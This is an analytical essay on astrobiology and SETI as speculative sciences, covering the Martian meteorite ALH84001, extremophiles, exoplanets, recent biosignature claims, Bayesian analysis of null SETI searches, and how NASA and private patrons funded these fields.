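*Exobiology: a critical review*, also from 1964, offers a reply of sorts by listing three ways to study the question. Chemists and biologists can work on how life began on Earth, because if it began easily here it may be common. Planetary scientists can measure conditions on other planets and work out whether anything could live there. Spacecraft can look for organisms directly, and this is the only method of the three that can succeed only if alien life exists. When Stanley Miller made amino acids from simple gases in 1953, he learned something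 about chemistry that would be true even if Earth were the only inhabited planet.

This answers about half of Simpson's objection. Exobiologists clearly had something to study, but a skeptic could accept all their results on the origin of life and still say that none concerned extraterrestrials.

### Hooks, proof and publicity

An empirical hook is a finding or object that lets researchers produce results whether or not a speculative field's central hypothesis is true. Astrobiology's central hypothesis is that life exists, or once existed, beyond Earth. A rock from Mars is a good hook because a geologist who studies it will learn about Mars even if it contains no signs of life.

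A speculative field can work on evidence that gives researchers something to measure, even though such evidence can leave the hypothesis as uncertain as before. Proof would settle the hypothesis. Publicity may bring in money and students, but it gives researchers nothing to measure.

One way to tell whether a speculative field has evidence to work on is to ask what its researchers could still publish if the hypothesis were false. The canals that the astronomer Percival Lowell thought he saw on Mars fail this test. They made Mars famous, but once better observations showed that they didn't exist, canal researchers had nothing left to study.

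### The Martian meteorite

Scientists can recognize a Martian meteorite partly because of the Viking landers, whose search for life on Mars was inconclusive. In 1982, two researchers at NASA's Johnson Space Center found that gas trapped in a meteorite from Antarctica almost perfectly matched the Martian air the landers had measured.

The potato-sized meteorite ALH84001 turned up in Antarctica in 1984, but nobody recognized it as Martian until 1993. According to Dick and Strick, it crystallized on Mars 4.5 billion years ago, an impact knocked it into space 16 million years ago, and it landed on Earth 13,000 years ago. It contains tiny globules of carbonate, a type of mineral that often forms in water. Chris Romanek, a carbonate specialist, etched some of the globules with acid and saw shapes that resembled supposed fossil bacteria from hot springs, which he knew from pictures.

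In January 1995 the Houston researchers showed their images to William Schopf, an expert on fossil microbes at the University of California, Los Angeles. He told them that nobody would believe the shapes were biological without organic matter. So they sent samples to a laboratory at Stanford without saying where the samples came from. The Stanford team found polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), ring-shaped carbon molecules that also occur in coal and car exhaust. The concentration rose toward the inside of the rock, which suggested that the PAHs had not seeped in on Earth.

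David McKay, Everett Gibson, Romanek and their colleagues published their case in Science in August 1996. It had four parts, and other scientists soon offered an explanation without life for each:

| Evidence | Why it might point to life | Explanation without life |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonate globules | Microbes often help such fine-grained carbonates to form on Earth, and oxygen isotopes suggested a temperature between 0 and 80°C | Ralph Harvey and Harry McSween found that the globules formed above 650°C, far too hot for life |
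| Magnetite and iron sulfide crystals | Some looked like crystals that bacteria make, and these minerals seldom form together without life | The magnetite came in many shapes, and some crystals had a defect never found in bacterial magnetite |
| PAHs | They can come from decayed organisms, and they were most common near the globules | They also form in space; or Antarctic meltwater carried them in, and they stuck to the carbonate |
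| Tiny ovals and rods | They resembled fossil bacteria | They were too small to hold the molecules that life needs, and some were the edges of mineral layers |

McKay's team admitted that none of their four lines of evidence was conclusive alone, but argued that the four were much stronger together, especially since all of the evidence lay in or near the same globules. Edward Stolper, a petrologist at Caltech, replied that he had "never bought the reasoning that the compounding of inconclusive arguments is conclusive".

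Stolper's objection is slightly too strong, because weak evidence can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four findings is twice as likely if Mars had life as if it didn't. If the findings are independent, all four together are 16 times as likely if Mars had life. Someone who started at even odds that it did should then be 94 percent confident, and someone who started at one in a thousand should be only 1.6 percent confident. Two careful people could therefore read the same paper and reach opposite conclusions.

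The findings were probably not independent, though. If PAHs stick to carbonate, finding them beside the globules adds very little evidence. A finding is also no longer evidence of life once researchers show it is just as likely without life.

That happened to much of the case within a few years. In 1998 NASA had the National Academy of Sciences convene 18 experts on microbes to decide how small a living thing can be. They settled on a minimum volume equal to that of a sphere 200 nanometers across, but allowed that primitive microbes might be smaller. That November McKay said his team no longer believed that objects less than 100 nanometers across indicated bacteria, which ruled out the objects in the 1996 paper as evidence of bacteria.

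The magnetite evidence held up longer. In 2001 Kathie Thomas-Keprta, one of McKay's co-authors, and her colleagues argued that about a quarter of the crystals matched those of bacteria that use magnetite to sense magnetic fields. Joseph Kirschvink, a Caltech expert on such crystals, came to support the biological explanation. The temperature question was also still open when Dick and Strick finished their book in 2004, with enough evidence of low temperatures that life remained possible. But most researchers had turned against the claim by then, and Cutts (2023), in *New Life Found on an Old Rock*, reports that scientists now mostly agree the evidence is not very convincing.

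The Martian meteorite ALH84001 still prompted useful research on how small life can be, how microbes turn into fossils, and which tiny minerals are reliable signs of life. Jeffrey Bada's group in San Diego found that nearly all the amino acids in ALH84001 and another Martian meteorite had come from Earth. The group was disputing McKay's claim, but its result will also help anyone who has to keep future samples from Mars clean.

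The argument also spread to fossils from Earth. At NASA's 1996 press conference, Schopf had presented the case against signs of life in the meteorite, and he liked to quote Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In 2002 a group led by Martin Brasier at Oxford argued that Schopf's best-known discovery, fossils almost 3.5 billion years old, might be mineral deposits that only looked like cells. Schopf defended them, and the dispute continued.

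Almost everyone who has praised the meteorite's effect on research, including some of the claim's critics, has received NASA funding, and so did Dick and Strick. But the studies were done, and most of them would have been worth doing even if Mars had never had life.

The publicity had little to do with this work. McKay's paper relied least on the ovals and rods and compared them with bacteria in only one paragraph. At the press conference, NASA showed newer, more dramatic pictures that no reviewer had seen, including one of a segmented shape that people called "the Worm". It was 250 nanometers long, which is long enough for a bacterium, but it was too thin. Television viewers cared more about the Worm than about isotopes. The attention helped NASA's budget, although people who worked there disagree about how much it helped astrobiology.

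### Microbes in extreme places

Extremophiles are organisms that live in conditions that would kill most others, such as very hot, cold or salty water. They became one of astrobiology's main subjects. If microbes can live in such places here, more places beyond Earth might be habitable.

In *The "Astrobiology" Fantasy of NASA*, Howard Gest, a microbiologist at Indiana University, complains that the agency's publicity made extremophiles sound like a recent discovery. Benjamin Volcani had found microbes in the Dead Sea in the 1940s, and Thomas Brock and others described many that live at high temperatures in the 1970s. Gest also argues that no amount of knowledge about microbes on Earth can be evidence of life anywhere else. He wanted NASA to drop the word "astrobiology" and go back to "exobiology" until someone found extraterrestrial life.

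Gest is right about the history and almost right about the evidence. Extremophiles are evidence that life can survive in a place, but not that it could have started there. A microbe in a salt lake may descend from ancestors that lived in much easier conditions and adapted over millions of years. To have had life, Mars would have needed either a place where life could begin or microbes arriving from somewhere else.

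Gest judged extremophiles as proof of extraterrestrial life, but they were useful to astrobiology because they connected it to research that other biologists valued. A microbiologist who works out how a cell survives in brine has a result that other microbiologists want, whatever anyone finds on Mars. A bacterium Brock found in Yellowstone's hot springs later supplied the heat-resistant enzyme that laboratories use to copy DNA.

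The same example also helps Gest because Brock didn't need astrobiology to make his discovery, so some of the extremophile research that NASA paid for would probably have happened under another name. The best case for a real connection between astrobiology and extremophile research is someone like Imre Friedmann, who studied microbes that live inside Antarctic rocks. In 2001 he and his colleagues reported that some of the magnetite in ALH84001 lay in chains, as it does in bacteria, a pattern few geologists would have known to look for.

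### Planets around other stars

In October 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz of the Geneva Observatory announced a planet around 51 Pegasi, a star much like the Sun. They inferred the planet's existence by measuring the star moving slightly toward Earth and away again about every four days, as it would if pulled by an orbiting planet's gravity. The planet, 51 Pegasi b, has roughly half the mass of Jupiter and orbits so close to its star that no known organism could live there.

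51 Pegasi b was a major discovery because it showed that ordinary stars had planets that existing telescopes could detect. Astronomers had already found planets in 1992, but those orbited a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star. 51 Pegasi b was also a giant planet close to its star. Theorists had expected giant planets to form far from their stars, so they had to explain how this one had ended up so close.

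Astronomers also find planets by measuring the starlight they block when they pass in front of their stars. The fraction blocked is roughly the square of the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's. Jupiter is about a tenth as wide as the Sun, so it would block 1 percent of the light. Earth is 1/109 as wide as the Sun and would block 0.008 percent, too little to measure reliably through the atmosphere. In 1996 Sagan had high hopes for a proposed space telescope called FRESIP, short for Frequency of Earth-Sized Inner Planets. NASA eventually launched it under the name Kepler, and it found more than 2,600 planets. NASA's count of confirmed planets from all telescopes passed 6,000 in September 2025.

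Planets around other stars, called exoplanets, are probably the best research subject astrobiology has had. An astronomer who finds a lifeless planet has as good a paper as one who finds a planet that might support life. Even a survey that found no planets like Earth would be important, because it would measure how rare they are.

The count of 6,000 known exoplanets doesn't measure how often life begins on them. If the chance is one in ten, hundreds of them may be inhabited, but if it is one in a trillion, almost certainly none are. SETI researchers can use the same planets as targets, but the planets' existence doesn't make a radio search that detects no signal a discovery.

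### Two claims from 2025

In April 2025, astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope reported signs of dimethyl sulfide or a closely related gas in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet between Earth and Neptune in size. When the planet crosses in front of its star, some starlight passes through its atmosphere, and each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. On Earth, most dimethyl sulfide comes from marine plankton.

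To conclude that K2-18b had life, scientists needed to show that the gas was there and that living things had made it. The evidence for both was weak. Random noise would produce a signal as strong as the team's about three times in a thousand, while physicists usually want that chance to be below one in a million before they claim a discovery. Feinstein and Seligman, two Michigan State astronomers, add in *The pursuit of truths* that ordinary chemistry can make the same gases without life. They were angry mainly about the press release, which they say was only about aliens. They feared that such stories would make the public lose trust in scientists just as the White House was proposing to cut NASA's science budget by nearly half. That fear is plausible, though they give no evidence that trust has fallen.

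The announcement about plankton gas on K2-18b was mostly publicity, and very little of the claim will remain if the gas turns out not to be there. The planet is still worth studying, and the observations will be useful either way, because the solar system has no planet of this size and astronomers want to know what its atmosphere contains.

In July 2024 the Perseverance rover found a rock, named Cheyava Falls, in an old river channel at the edge of Jezero crater, which once held a lake. It contains organic carbon and small pale spots with dark rims. The spots are rich in an iron phosphate and an iron sulfide that microbes on Earth can produce when they get energy from organic matter. Heat or acid can produce similar minerals without microbes, but the rover's scientists saw no sign that the rock had been very hot or acidic. In September 2025 NASA called the spots a potential biosignature.

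The sulfide is probably greigite, which McKay's team had also reported in ALH84001. But they had to admit at the start of their paper that they knew nothing about where on Mars their rock had come from, while the rover's scientists could photograph and analyze the rocks around Cheyava Falls. John Kerridge, a skeptic about the meteorite, had argued in the 1990s that NASA should find dried-up lakes from orbit before choosing any samples, and Jezero is one of those lakes.

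Cheyava Falls, a Martian rock, is a better subject for research than the K2-18b claim. Even if nothing ever lived there, geologists will learn how iron, sulfur and organic matter reacted in cold Martian mud. The astrobiologists surveyed in 2025 also found the rock more persuasive, though few were convinced. Perseverance has drilled a sample, but it is still on Mars, and laboratories on Earth will probably have to examine it before anyone can settle whether anything lived there.

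### What SETI learns from finding nothing

SETI has no physical evidence comparable to a Martian rock, so its researchers have to work with the absence of detected signals. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) compare this position with early attempts to detect neutrinos, particles that the Sun emits. The first experiment found none and could only set an upper limit far above the number anyone expected. A reviewer joked that this was like standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon and concluding that it was more than eight feet away. Physicists eventually detected solar neutrinos.

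The neutrino comparison makes SETI look slightly stronger than it is. Physicists had a theory that predicted roughly how many neutrinos to expect, so they knew how sensitive a detector they needed, whereas SETI researchers have no such prediction.

A simple formula shows how much a failed search should change someone's mind. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a detectable signal exists, and let f be the share of the possible places and frequencies that the search covers. The search can find nothing for two reasons. Either there is no signal, which has probability 1 − p, or there is one in the part that nobody searched, which has probability p(1 − f). These add up to 1 − pf. The probability that a signal exists after all is therefore:

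P(exists | nothing found) = p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

| Share searched (f) | If p was 0.1 | If p was 0.5 | If p was 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0999 | 0.49975 | 0.8999 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.333 | 0.818 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.091 | 0.474 |

Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that there is something to find should barely lower that estimate if researchers search a thousandth of the possibilities and find nothing. If they search nine-tenths and still find nothing, the estimate should fall to about 9 percent.

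The formula depends on several assumptions:

- There is either one signal or none.
- If there is one, it is somewhere in the space that the researchers have defined.
- It is equally likely to be in any part of that space.
- The search would certainly notice it in any part that it covers.

The assumption of a single signal matters most. If there were k signals scattered at random, a search covering a fraction f of the space would miss them all with probability (1 − f)^k. With 1,000 signals and a thousandth of the space searched, that is about 37 percent, so someone who began at even odds between 1,000 signals and none should lower the probability of the signals to 27 percent. Even a small search can therefore be evidence against a crowded galaxy, though it provides almost no evidence about a nearly empty one.

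### How much of the sky has anyone searched?

SETI researchers call the space of possible signals the "cosmic haystack". It is much larger than the sky, because a telescope must also be listening at the right frequency and the right time, with enough sensitivity. Wright and colleagues described it with eight dimensions and set limits for most of them:

| Property of the signal | Range |
|---|---|
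| Power | At least as strong as the planetary radar at Arecibo |
| Distance | Up to about 33,000 light-years, roughly as far as the center of the galaxy |
| Direction | The whole sky |
| Frequency | 10 to 115,000 megahertz |
| Width of the signal | Up to 20 megahertz |
| Repetition | From continuous to once a year |

They then calculated that the main radio searches had together covered 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the haystack, about the same fraction as a small swimming pool (8,000 liters) is of Earth's oceans. In the formula, a search of this size that found nothing would lower a probability of one half by 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

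Jill Tarter and her colleagues made a similar estimate in 2010, using nine dimensions. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives their range as 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, equivalent to between a few drops and 2,100 liters of the oceans. The top of the range is 30 million times the bottom, entirely because nobody knows whether a transmitter would last for 100 years or 3 billion.

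None of these numbers deserves much confidence. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that the haystack of Wright and colleagues takes no account of where signals are likely to be. Much of it, such as the empty space between stars, may have no chance of containing one, and it gives a lot of weight to very high frequencies. The formula requires the probability that a signal lies in the part researchers have searched, but they have measured only that part's share of the volume. If aliens prefer nearby stars and the frequency of hydrogen, as Cocconi and Morrison guessed, f could be vastly larger than 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. If they use lasers instead, f would be zero for radio searches.

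The share also depends on the claim being tested. One survey by Breakthrough Listen, the privately funded search, covered 692 stars. Wright and colleagues count it as a complete search of those stars for continuous, narrowband signals within its frequency range and above about 5 trillion watts. It found none, so there were almost certainly none at the time. Yet the same survey could not rule out one-megawatt beacons spread through space less than a light-year apart. SETI researchers have answered some very narrow questions but made hardly any progress on whether extraterrestrial intelligence exists.

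### Gibbons, Mayr and Sagan

In 1994 John Gibbons, the White House science adviser, thought scientists would already have heard anything obvious. He was talking about the broad question. Someone who starts at even odds on that question should drop to 10 percent only after a search that covered 89 percent of the possibilities and found nothing. The estimate by Wright and colleagues is far below 89 percent, even though it includes many searches made after Gibbons spoke.

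Gibbons's word "obviously" makes his claim slightly easier to defend, because a strong signal is easier to find than a weak one. But even if the signals were strong, astronomers who had searched 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the haystack would have a good chance of finding one only if there were about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them scattered at random, or some 400,000 for every star in the galaxy. In Vakoch's collection, Garber notes that Congress had already canceled HRMS when Gibbons made the claim, so he may have been defending a decision after the fact.

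Ernst Mayr made a much better case. In the debate published as Mayr and Sagan (1996), in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, the biologist listed eight conditions for SETI to succeed and rated each one. Sagan had an answer to most of them:

| Mayr's condition | Mayr's rating | Sagan's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Life can begin repeatedly | Probable | Agreed; it appeared on Earth almost as soon as it could |
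| Other habitable planets exist | Probable | Agreed; perhaps one or two for every Sun-like star |
| Conditions on the planet allow intelligence | Improbable | Many planets should keep their oceans for billions of years |
| Life evolves toward high intelligence | Highly improbable | Many different paths could lead there |
| It becomes intelligent enough for civilization | Improbable | Chimpanzees and bonobos already make tools |
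| The civilization can send and receive signals | Improbable | It needs radar to protect itself from asteroids |
| Its sense organs suit electronic signals | Improbable | Instruments can do the work |
| It lasts a long time and keeps transmitting | Improbable | The danger from asteroids never ends, so survivors keep the technology |

Sagan clearly has the better argument about sense organs, since humans can't sense radio waves either. Mayr's argument about asteroids is stronger than Sagan's, because he asked how the survivors of an impact would be selected for skill in electronics and Sagan never answered.

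Mayr then multiplied his six improbable conditions together and got what he called an improbability "of astronomic dimensions". But he didn't say how improbable each condition was or how many planets had a chance to meet them. Sagan put the number of stars in the galaxy at 400 billion. If each star has one suitable planet and each condition has a one in ten chance, the expected number of planets that meet all six is 400,000. If each condition has a one in a hundred chance, the expected number is 0.4, so Mayr's conclusion depends on how improbable each condition is.

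Mayr's strongest evidence was that only one of perhaps 50 billion species on Earth had developed a civilization. Sagan answered that SETI needs only one such species per planet, and that the only inhabited planet anyone had studied had produced one. If we can generalize from Earth, he argued, then inhabited planets should usually produce intelligence, and if we can't, Mayr's figure is useless too. This is a good reply to Mayr, but it is a poor argument for aliens because anyone able to have this debate must live on a planet with intelligent life, however rare such planets are.

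Mayr also said that SETI was bound to get a negative result, and that this result would provide no evidence about whether extraterrestrial intelligence exists. By the formula, he was almost exactly right about the evidence from searches as small as those done so far. On this point he agrees with SETI's supporters and disagrees with Gibbons. But a negative result from a search that covered nine-tenths of the possibilities would provide a great deal of evidence.

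The formula also supports an argument Mayr didn't use. The chance that a search finds its one signal is p × f, so when f is tiny, success is unlikely even for someone who is sure the signal exists. SETI's supporters who cite the size of the search space to excuse past failures must also account for it when they ask for money to search a little more.

Centauri Dreams' *Into the Cosmic Haystack* (2018) quotes Wright's warning that people should not conclude that the haystack is too big to bother with. Astronomers would need to search all of it only to prove that it contained no needles, and if there are many, they might find one early. That is true, but Mayr and Sagan disagreed about whether there are many.

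Better equipment is a stronger reason to continue. Receivers can now cover several thousand megahertz at once, and Wright and colleagues say that modern instruments cover the search space orders of magnitude faster than those of the 1980s. This has lowered the cost of searching each part of it, which weakens Mayr's complaint that SETI isn't worth the money. But cheaper searching doesn't give SETI evidence to work on. If nobody is transmitting, a faster telescope will only produce better upper limits, which few scientists outside SETI have any use for.

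## What patrons provide and what they demand

A patron is a person or body that funds a field and defends it to others. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, was a patron of SETI who publicly supported HRMS but lost it in 1993. Less than two years later, he based astrobiology at Ames Research Center. He had probably not changed his mind about alien life, but he could do much more for astrobiology than for SETI, and astrobiology was more useful to him.

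Patrons can give more than money. They can protect a field from people who want to cut it, and lend it prestige. If they spread their money widely enough, they also create a constituency, meaning people who would lose something if the funding stopped. SETI and astrobiology differed on every count:

| What a patron can give | SETI | Astrobiology |
|---|---|---|
| Money | NASA until 1994, then mostly a few rich donors | NASA, through open competitions |
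| Political protection | A few senators, and NASA leaders with bigger projects to defend | NASA's administrator until 2001; since then, mostly the general support in Congress for NASA science |
| Prestige | Famous scientists who signed a petition | A Nobel laureate who ran the institute |
| Constituency | Staff at two NASA centers in California and very few contractors | Lead teams in 11 states and the District of Columbia by 2003 |

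### A research center without a mission

In March 1995 a team from NASA headquarters visited Ames to discuss changes to its research, as part of a review to find budget cuts. Ames had been home to exobiology and the SETI program, and headquarters was taking work away from it. Cowing recalls rumors that NASA would close the center. In his account, Ames needed something to do, so headquarters assigned it a task called astrobiology and let it define the term.

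The NASA Astrobiology Institute's own history is more flattering to Ames. NASA's chief scientist, France Cordova, wrote that March that Ames had, for its size, one of the strongest intellectual workforces of any NASA center. She recommended that it have a key role in "planetary biology" and work toward a science institute. The two accounts are compatible, since a center can have excellent scientists but too little work that headquarters wants to fund.

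On 19 May, Goldin held a press conference at Ames, named it NASA's lead center for astrobiology and asked its staff to keep exploring the idea of an institute. This was almost five months before astronomers announced 51 Pegasi b and more than a year before the claim about the Martian meteorite. Neither can explain why NASA took up astrobiology, though both probably made it easier to expand.

The meteorite discovery seems to have increased Goldin's enthusiasm. In a farewell speech, he recalled telling his father, a biologist dying of cancer, about it some eight weeks before the public heard. His father lived to watch the announcement on television. Cowing, who saw Goldin tear up as he told the story, thinks astrobiology will be Goldin's most important legacy. Cowing was criticizing Goldin's successors at the time, so he had a reason to praise him. But he also describes how Goldin supported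 the field in practice, by letting the planners decide how much astrobiology should include.

Goldin's support helped SETI less than it helped astrobiology because saving HRMS required votes in the Senate. He could assign astrobiology to Ames on his own authority, as long as Congress approved NASA's overall budget. The assignment also solved a problem for him, since closing Ames would probably have angered its staff and California's members of Congress. Supporting SETI could only use up political favors he needed for the space station.

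### The institute and its laureate

NASA spent 1996 and 1997 working out what an astrobiology institute should be. Gerald Soffen, who had agreed to fund SETI's development in the early 1980s, became the special assistant for astrobiology at headquarters. In July 1997 headquarters formally put Ames in charge of the institute, and in October NASA invited research groups to apply. It received 52 proposals according to the institute's history, or 53, including five from overseas, according to Bunk's *Astrobiology Makes Debut Under NASA*.

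A panel of 31 outside reviewers chose 11 teams, which NASA announced in May 1998. Only three were at NASA centers, and the rest were at universities or private research institutes, such as Harvard and the Marine Biological Laboratory in Massachusetts. David McKay, who had led the work on the meteorite, headed the team at Johnson Space Center.

When the team leaders met in Washington that June, according to Bunk, the institute had no director and no formal definition of astrobiology. Many of them had never met. NASA had already set aside $9 million to fund them through 1999. In July, scientists and managers gathered at Ames to write a list of ten goals and seventeen narrower objectives, which NASA adopted in December. The agency arguably chose whom to fund before it decided what the field was, so the people who wrote the definition included some who already had a stake in the result.

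The NAI was a "virtual institute", so the teams stayed where they were and met mostly by videoconference. A chemist could join without giving up a post in a chemistry department, which removed much of the career risk of entering a new field. NASA did not have to put up a building or hire hundreds of researchers.

In return, NASA required each team to submit an annual report on its projects, publications and work with schools and the public, and to show which of the official objectives each project served. Teams also had to compete again after five years. These rules favored scientists who could explain their work in astrobiology's terms.

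Baruch Blumberg became the institute's first permanent director in May 1999. He had shared a Nobel Prize in 1976 for research on hepatitis B, and he came from a cancer center in Philadelphia. Goldin presided over his appointment on live television and said the rewards of astrobiology might exceed those of everything NASA had done. Blumberg stayed until October 2002.

Cowing writes that hiring Blumberg gave the new field of astrobiology "immense credibility". Seven Nobel laureates had signed Carl Sagan's petition for SETI in 1982, but Blumberg gave astrobiology more than three years of work. He also had no earlier career in exobiology to defend.

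The effect of Blumberg's prestige is hard to measure. NASA had chosen and funded the first 11 teams before he arrived. The second competition, in 2000, drew only 28 proposals, about half as many as the first, although it probably offered fewer places. His reputation may have mattered more to journalists and politicians than to applicants, who already had a financial reason to apply.

The available budget figures cover different parts of astrobiology, so they show its growth only roughly:

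| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | NASA's exobiology program | $8.4 million |
| 1998–1999 | The NAI's first teams | $9 million |
| 2002 | All NASA astrobiology | Nearly $50 million |
| Fiscal year 2007, proposed | All NASA astrobiology | Half the previous level |
| 2007 | The NAI | About $17 million |

The last figure is an estimate. The institute's director awarded a little over $1.7 million to 18 projects that year, which the NAI describes as about a tenth of its budget.

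### Lead teams in eleven states

NASA added four teams in 2001. In 2003 it replaced the original 11 with 12, for a total of 16. Six of the original institutions won again, but Harvard and McKay's team did not. The SETI Institute also won, with a proposal on planetary biology, evolution and intelligence.

HRMS was based mainly at Ames and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, both in California, and observed from Puerto Rico, which has no senators. So only two senators had a large part of the program in their state. By 2003 the NAI had lead teams in 11 states and the District of Columbia, so 22 senators had at least one in their states. Each team also had partners elsewhere.

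The extra senators alone would not have saved HRMS. The motion to protect it got 23 votes. Even if 22 more senators had gained a team to defend, and all of them had switched from opposing the motion to supporting it, it would have received only 45 votes. A wide constituency gives a program some initial support, but the program still has to persuade many senators who get nothing from it.

Not every senator would fight for a team. An NAI budget of $17 million divided among 16 teams comes to about $1 million each, before the institute's own expenses. That pays for a few researchers, far fewer jobs than the space station or the Super Collider provided. The NAI's recipients mattered more as potential advocates. A senator who proposed abolishing the institute would have heard from university scientists at home, whereas Senator Bryan could attack HRMS without upsetting anyone in Nevada.

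Nobody in the Senate tested this, so the protection is partly assumed. The first serious threat to the NAI came from NASA itself.

### The cuts of 2006 and the end of the institute

Goldin left NASA in 2001. His successor, Sean O'Keefe, let astrobiology grow, but Michael Griffin, who took over in 2005, thought much less of it. In January 2006 NASA headquarters proposed halving astrobiology funding in the next fiscal year and making proportionate cuts in the current one. Cowing reports, secondhand, that Mary Cleave, who ran NASA's science programs, answered complaints with "Dan Goldin doesn't work here any more". The remark illustrates how a field that relies on one administrator's support can lose it after he leaves.

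The NAI cut its central staff and canceled its next general meeting. Four teams reached the end of their five-year terms that summer. Outside scientists had already reviewed proposals for replacements, but NASA chose none of them in 2006, so the institute shrank from 16 teams to 12.

The institute recovered somewhat in May 2007, when NASA selected four teams from those same proposals, in Montana, Wisconsin, Massachusetts and Washington State, bringing the total back to 16. In November 2006 Blumberg, a supporter of the institute, had pointed out that astrobiology research or teaching was taking place in all 50 states and at 38 of the country's top 50 research universities, and he counted 222 research institutions in all. The claim was generous, since it included educational activities "at some level", but supporters of HRMS could never have made a similar one.

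This does not prove that the constituency saved the NAI, because NASA may have planned to choose the new teams as soon as its budget settled. But NASA's other life sciences did much worse. By Cowing's account, they had almost disappeared by 2006, although he was trying to rally support for astrobiology and may have exaggerated. If he is right, the officials who had opposed astrobiology as a competitor ended up with less than astrobiology did.

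Even a fairly small loss of funding can shut down a young field's institutions. Graduate students founded the Society for the Study of Astrobiology in July 2004, but it closed the following year because its leader lost his doctoral funding.

The NAI lasted until the end of 2019. NASA says it tried a new kind of organization, the research coordination network, in 2014 because exoplanet research had become so complex and varied. The first network linked five teams that had applied through the NAI's competitions with 13 that held ordinary NASA grants. NASA judged it a success, set up more networks and closed the institute. There are now five networks, on subjects such as life detection and ocean worlds.

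This is NASA's own explanation, and agencies seldom say they closed something to save money. But the change seems to have been more than a cut, because the networks took in scientists who had never belonged to an NAI team. NASA described the first network as providing only "minimal coordination support", so its members got their research money elsewhere. The change also hurt astrobiologists politically because, although they kept their grants, they lost an institute with a director, a budget and a name that its supporters could defend.

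### Private money for SETI

After NASA closed HRMS, the SETI Institute in California raised about $7.5 million to continue the search of nearby stars as Project Phoenix. The donors were mostly founders of technology companies, including William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore and Paul Allen. The money would have lasted about seven months at the rate HRMS was spending, but the institute made it last longer by borrowing equipment that NASA had already paid for.

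| Project | Private money | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Project Phoenix | $7.5 million to start | Observed from 1995 to 2004 |
| Allen Telescope Array | About $50 million, including some public money | Observing since 2007 |
| Breakthrough Listen | $100 million pledged | Ten years from 2015 |
| Franklin Antonio's bequest | $200 million | Announced in 2023 |

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave more than half of the money for the Allen Telescope Array. The plan was for 350 radio dishes in northern California, but the money paid for only 42. The University of California, Berkeley, ran the site, partly with money from the state and the National Science Foundation. When that money ran out, the array stopped observing in April 2011. Running the site cost about $1.5 million a year, only 3 percent of what the array had cost to build. Members of the public gave more than $200,000, and the search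 resumed in December.

The shutdown shows a common weakness of private patronage. Allen got a telescope named after him, but donors find it less satisfying to pay for running costs such as electricity. A private patron can also withdraw without explaining the decision to anyone.

Breakthrough Listen dealt with part of this problem by paying to use existing telescopes. Its main donor, the investor Yuri Milner, pledged $100 million over ten years. That is $10 million a year, a little less than NASA spent on HRMS in its last year, though a dollar was worth much less by 2015.

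The ten-year term of Breakthrough Listen's original pledge ended in July 2025. The project has continued since, and its future depends on its donors. Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* introduces it in the past tense. However, *Agentic AI Joins the Search for Extraterrestrial Signals* (Cowing, 2026) reports that Breakthrough Listen and the SETI Institute were adding AI agents to their daily search as of November 2026. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (Cowing, 2026) describes the project as the most comprehensive search for technosignatures to date.

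The SETI Institute's own position looks more secure. Antonio, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm, helped pay for the Allen Telescope Array before he died in 2022. If the institute invested his $200 million and spent 4 percent of it each year, it would have $8 million a year indefinitely. Not all of the money would go to SETI, since many of the institute's scientists study planets and microbes.

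*A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Cowing, 2026) reports the SETI Institute's largest campaign with the array so far. The telescopes watched the part of the sky directly opposite the Sun, where any observers would see Earth pass in front of the Sun and might choose that moment to send a signal.

### Does private money let the government off?

NASA's 2015 astrobiology strategy described SETI as privately funded, which could suggest that taxpayers need not support it. That view has some merit. NASA turns down many good proposals, and most of the scientists it rejects have no wealthy donor to ask. Public money can also replace private money instead of adding to it. If NASA gave a search $1 million a year and the search's donor then gave $800,000 less, the search would gain only $200,000, and NASA could have done more good by spending the money elsewhere.

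There is little sign that this would have happened to SETI. Milner promised his $100 million in advance. By Wright's count, federal grants for SETI searches averaged about $260,000 a year from 2001 to 2019, which is too little to make a donor giving $10 million a year reconsider.

Congress ended HRMS before private donors had offered to replace it, so private money was not the reason for dropping it. For more than twenty years afterward, donors gave far less than NASA had planned to spend, though their money may have become a reason not to bring SETI back.

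SETI's private projects have also depended heavily on public money and equipment. Phoenix borrowed NASA's equipment, and the Allen Telescope Array stopped operating when its public funding ran short. Breakthrough Listen has done much of its work at Green Bank, Drake's old observatory, which the National Science Foundation helps to fund. In 2026 the White House proposed closing the observatory. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee rejected the plan. If the observatory closed, Milner could not easily buy another telescope like it.

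Private donors did not provide everything that NASA could have, either. They usually support a few chosen groups, whereas any university can enter a public competition. In 2019 Wright counted five SETI doctorates, none from after Breakthrough Listen began. The project did attract Sofia Sheikh, though, so its effect on training may have taken longer to show.

In other subjects, NASA does not disqualify projects for having private money. A private foundation paid for most of the two Keck telescopes in Hawaii, and NASA bought a share of them in the 1990s so that astronomers could use them to study planets around other stars. Reviewers can reasonably ask what other funding an applicant has and give a well-funded team a lower priority. Other funding would have been a good reason to reject some SETI proposals, but not to refuse to read SETI proposals at all.

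### The White House proposes, and Congress refuses

Congress ended NASA's SETI program in 1993, although the agency's leaders wanted to keep it. In the latest disputes over NASA's science budget, Congress has instead opposed cuts sought by the White House. It refused a May 2025 proposal to cut the agency's science funding by 47 percent for fiscal year 2026.

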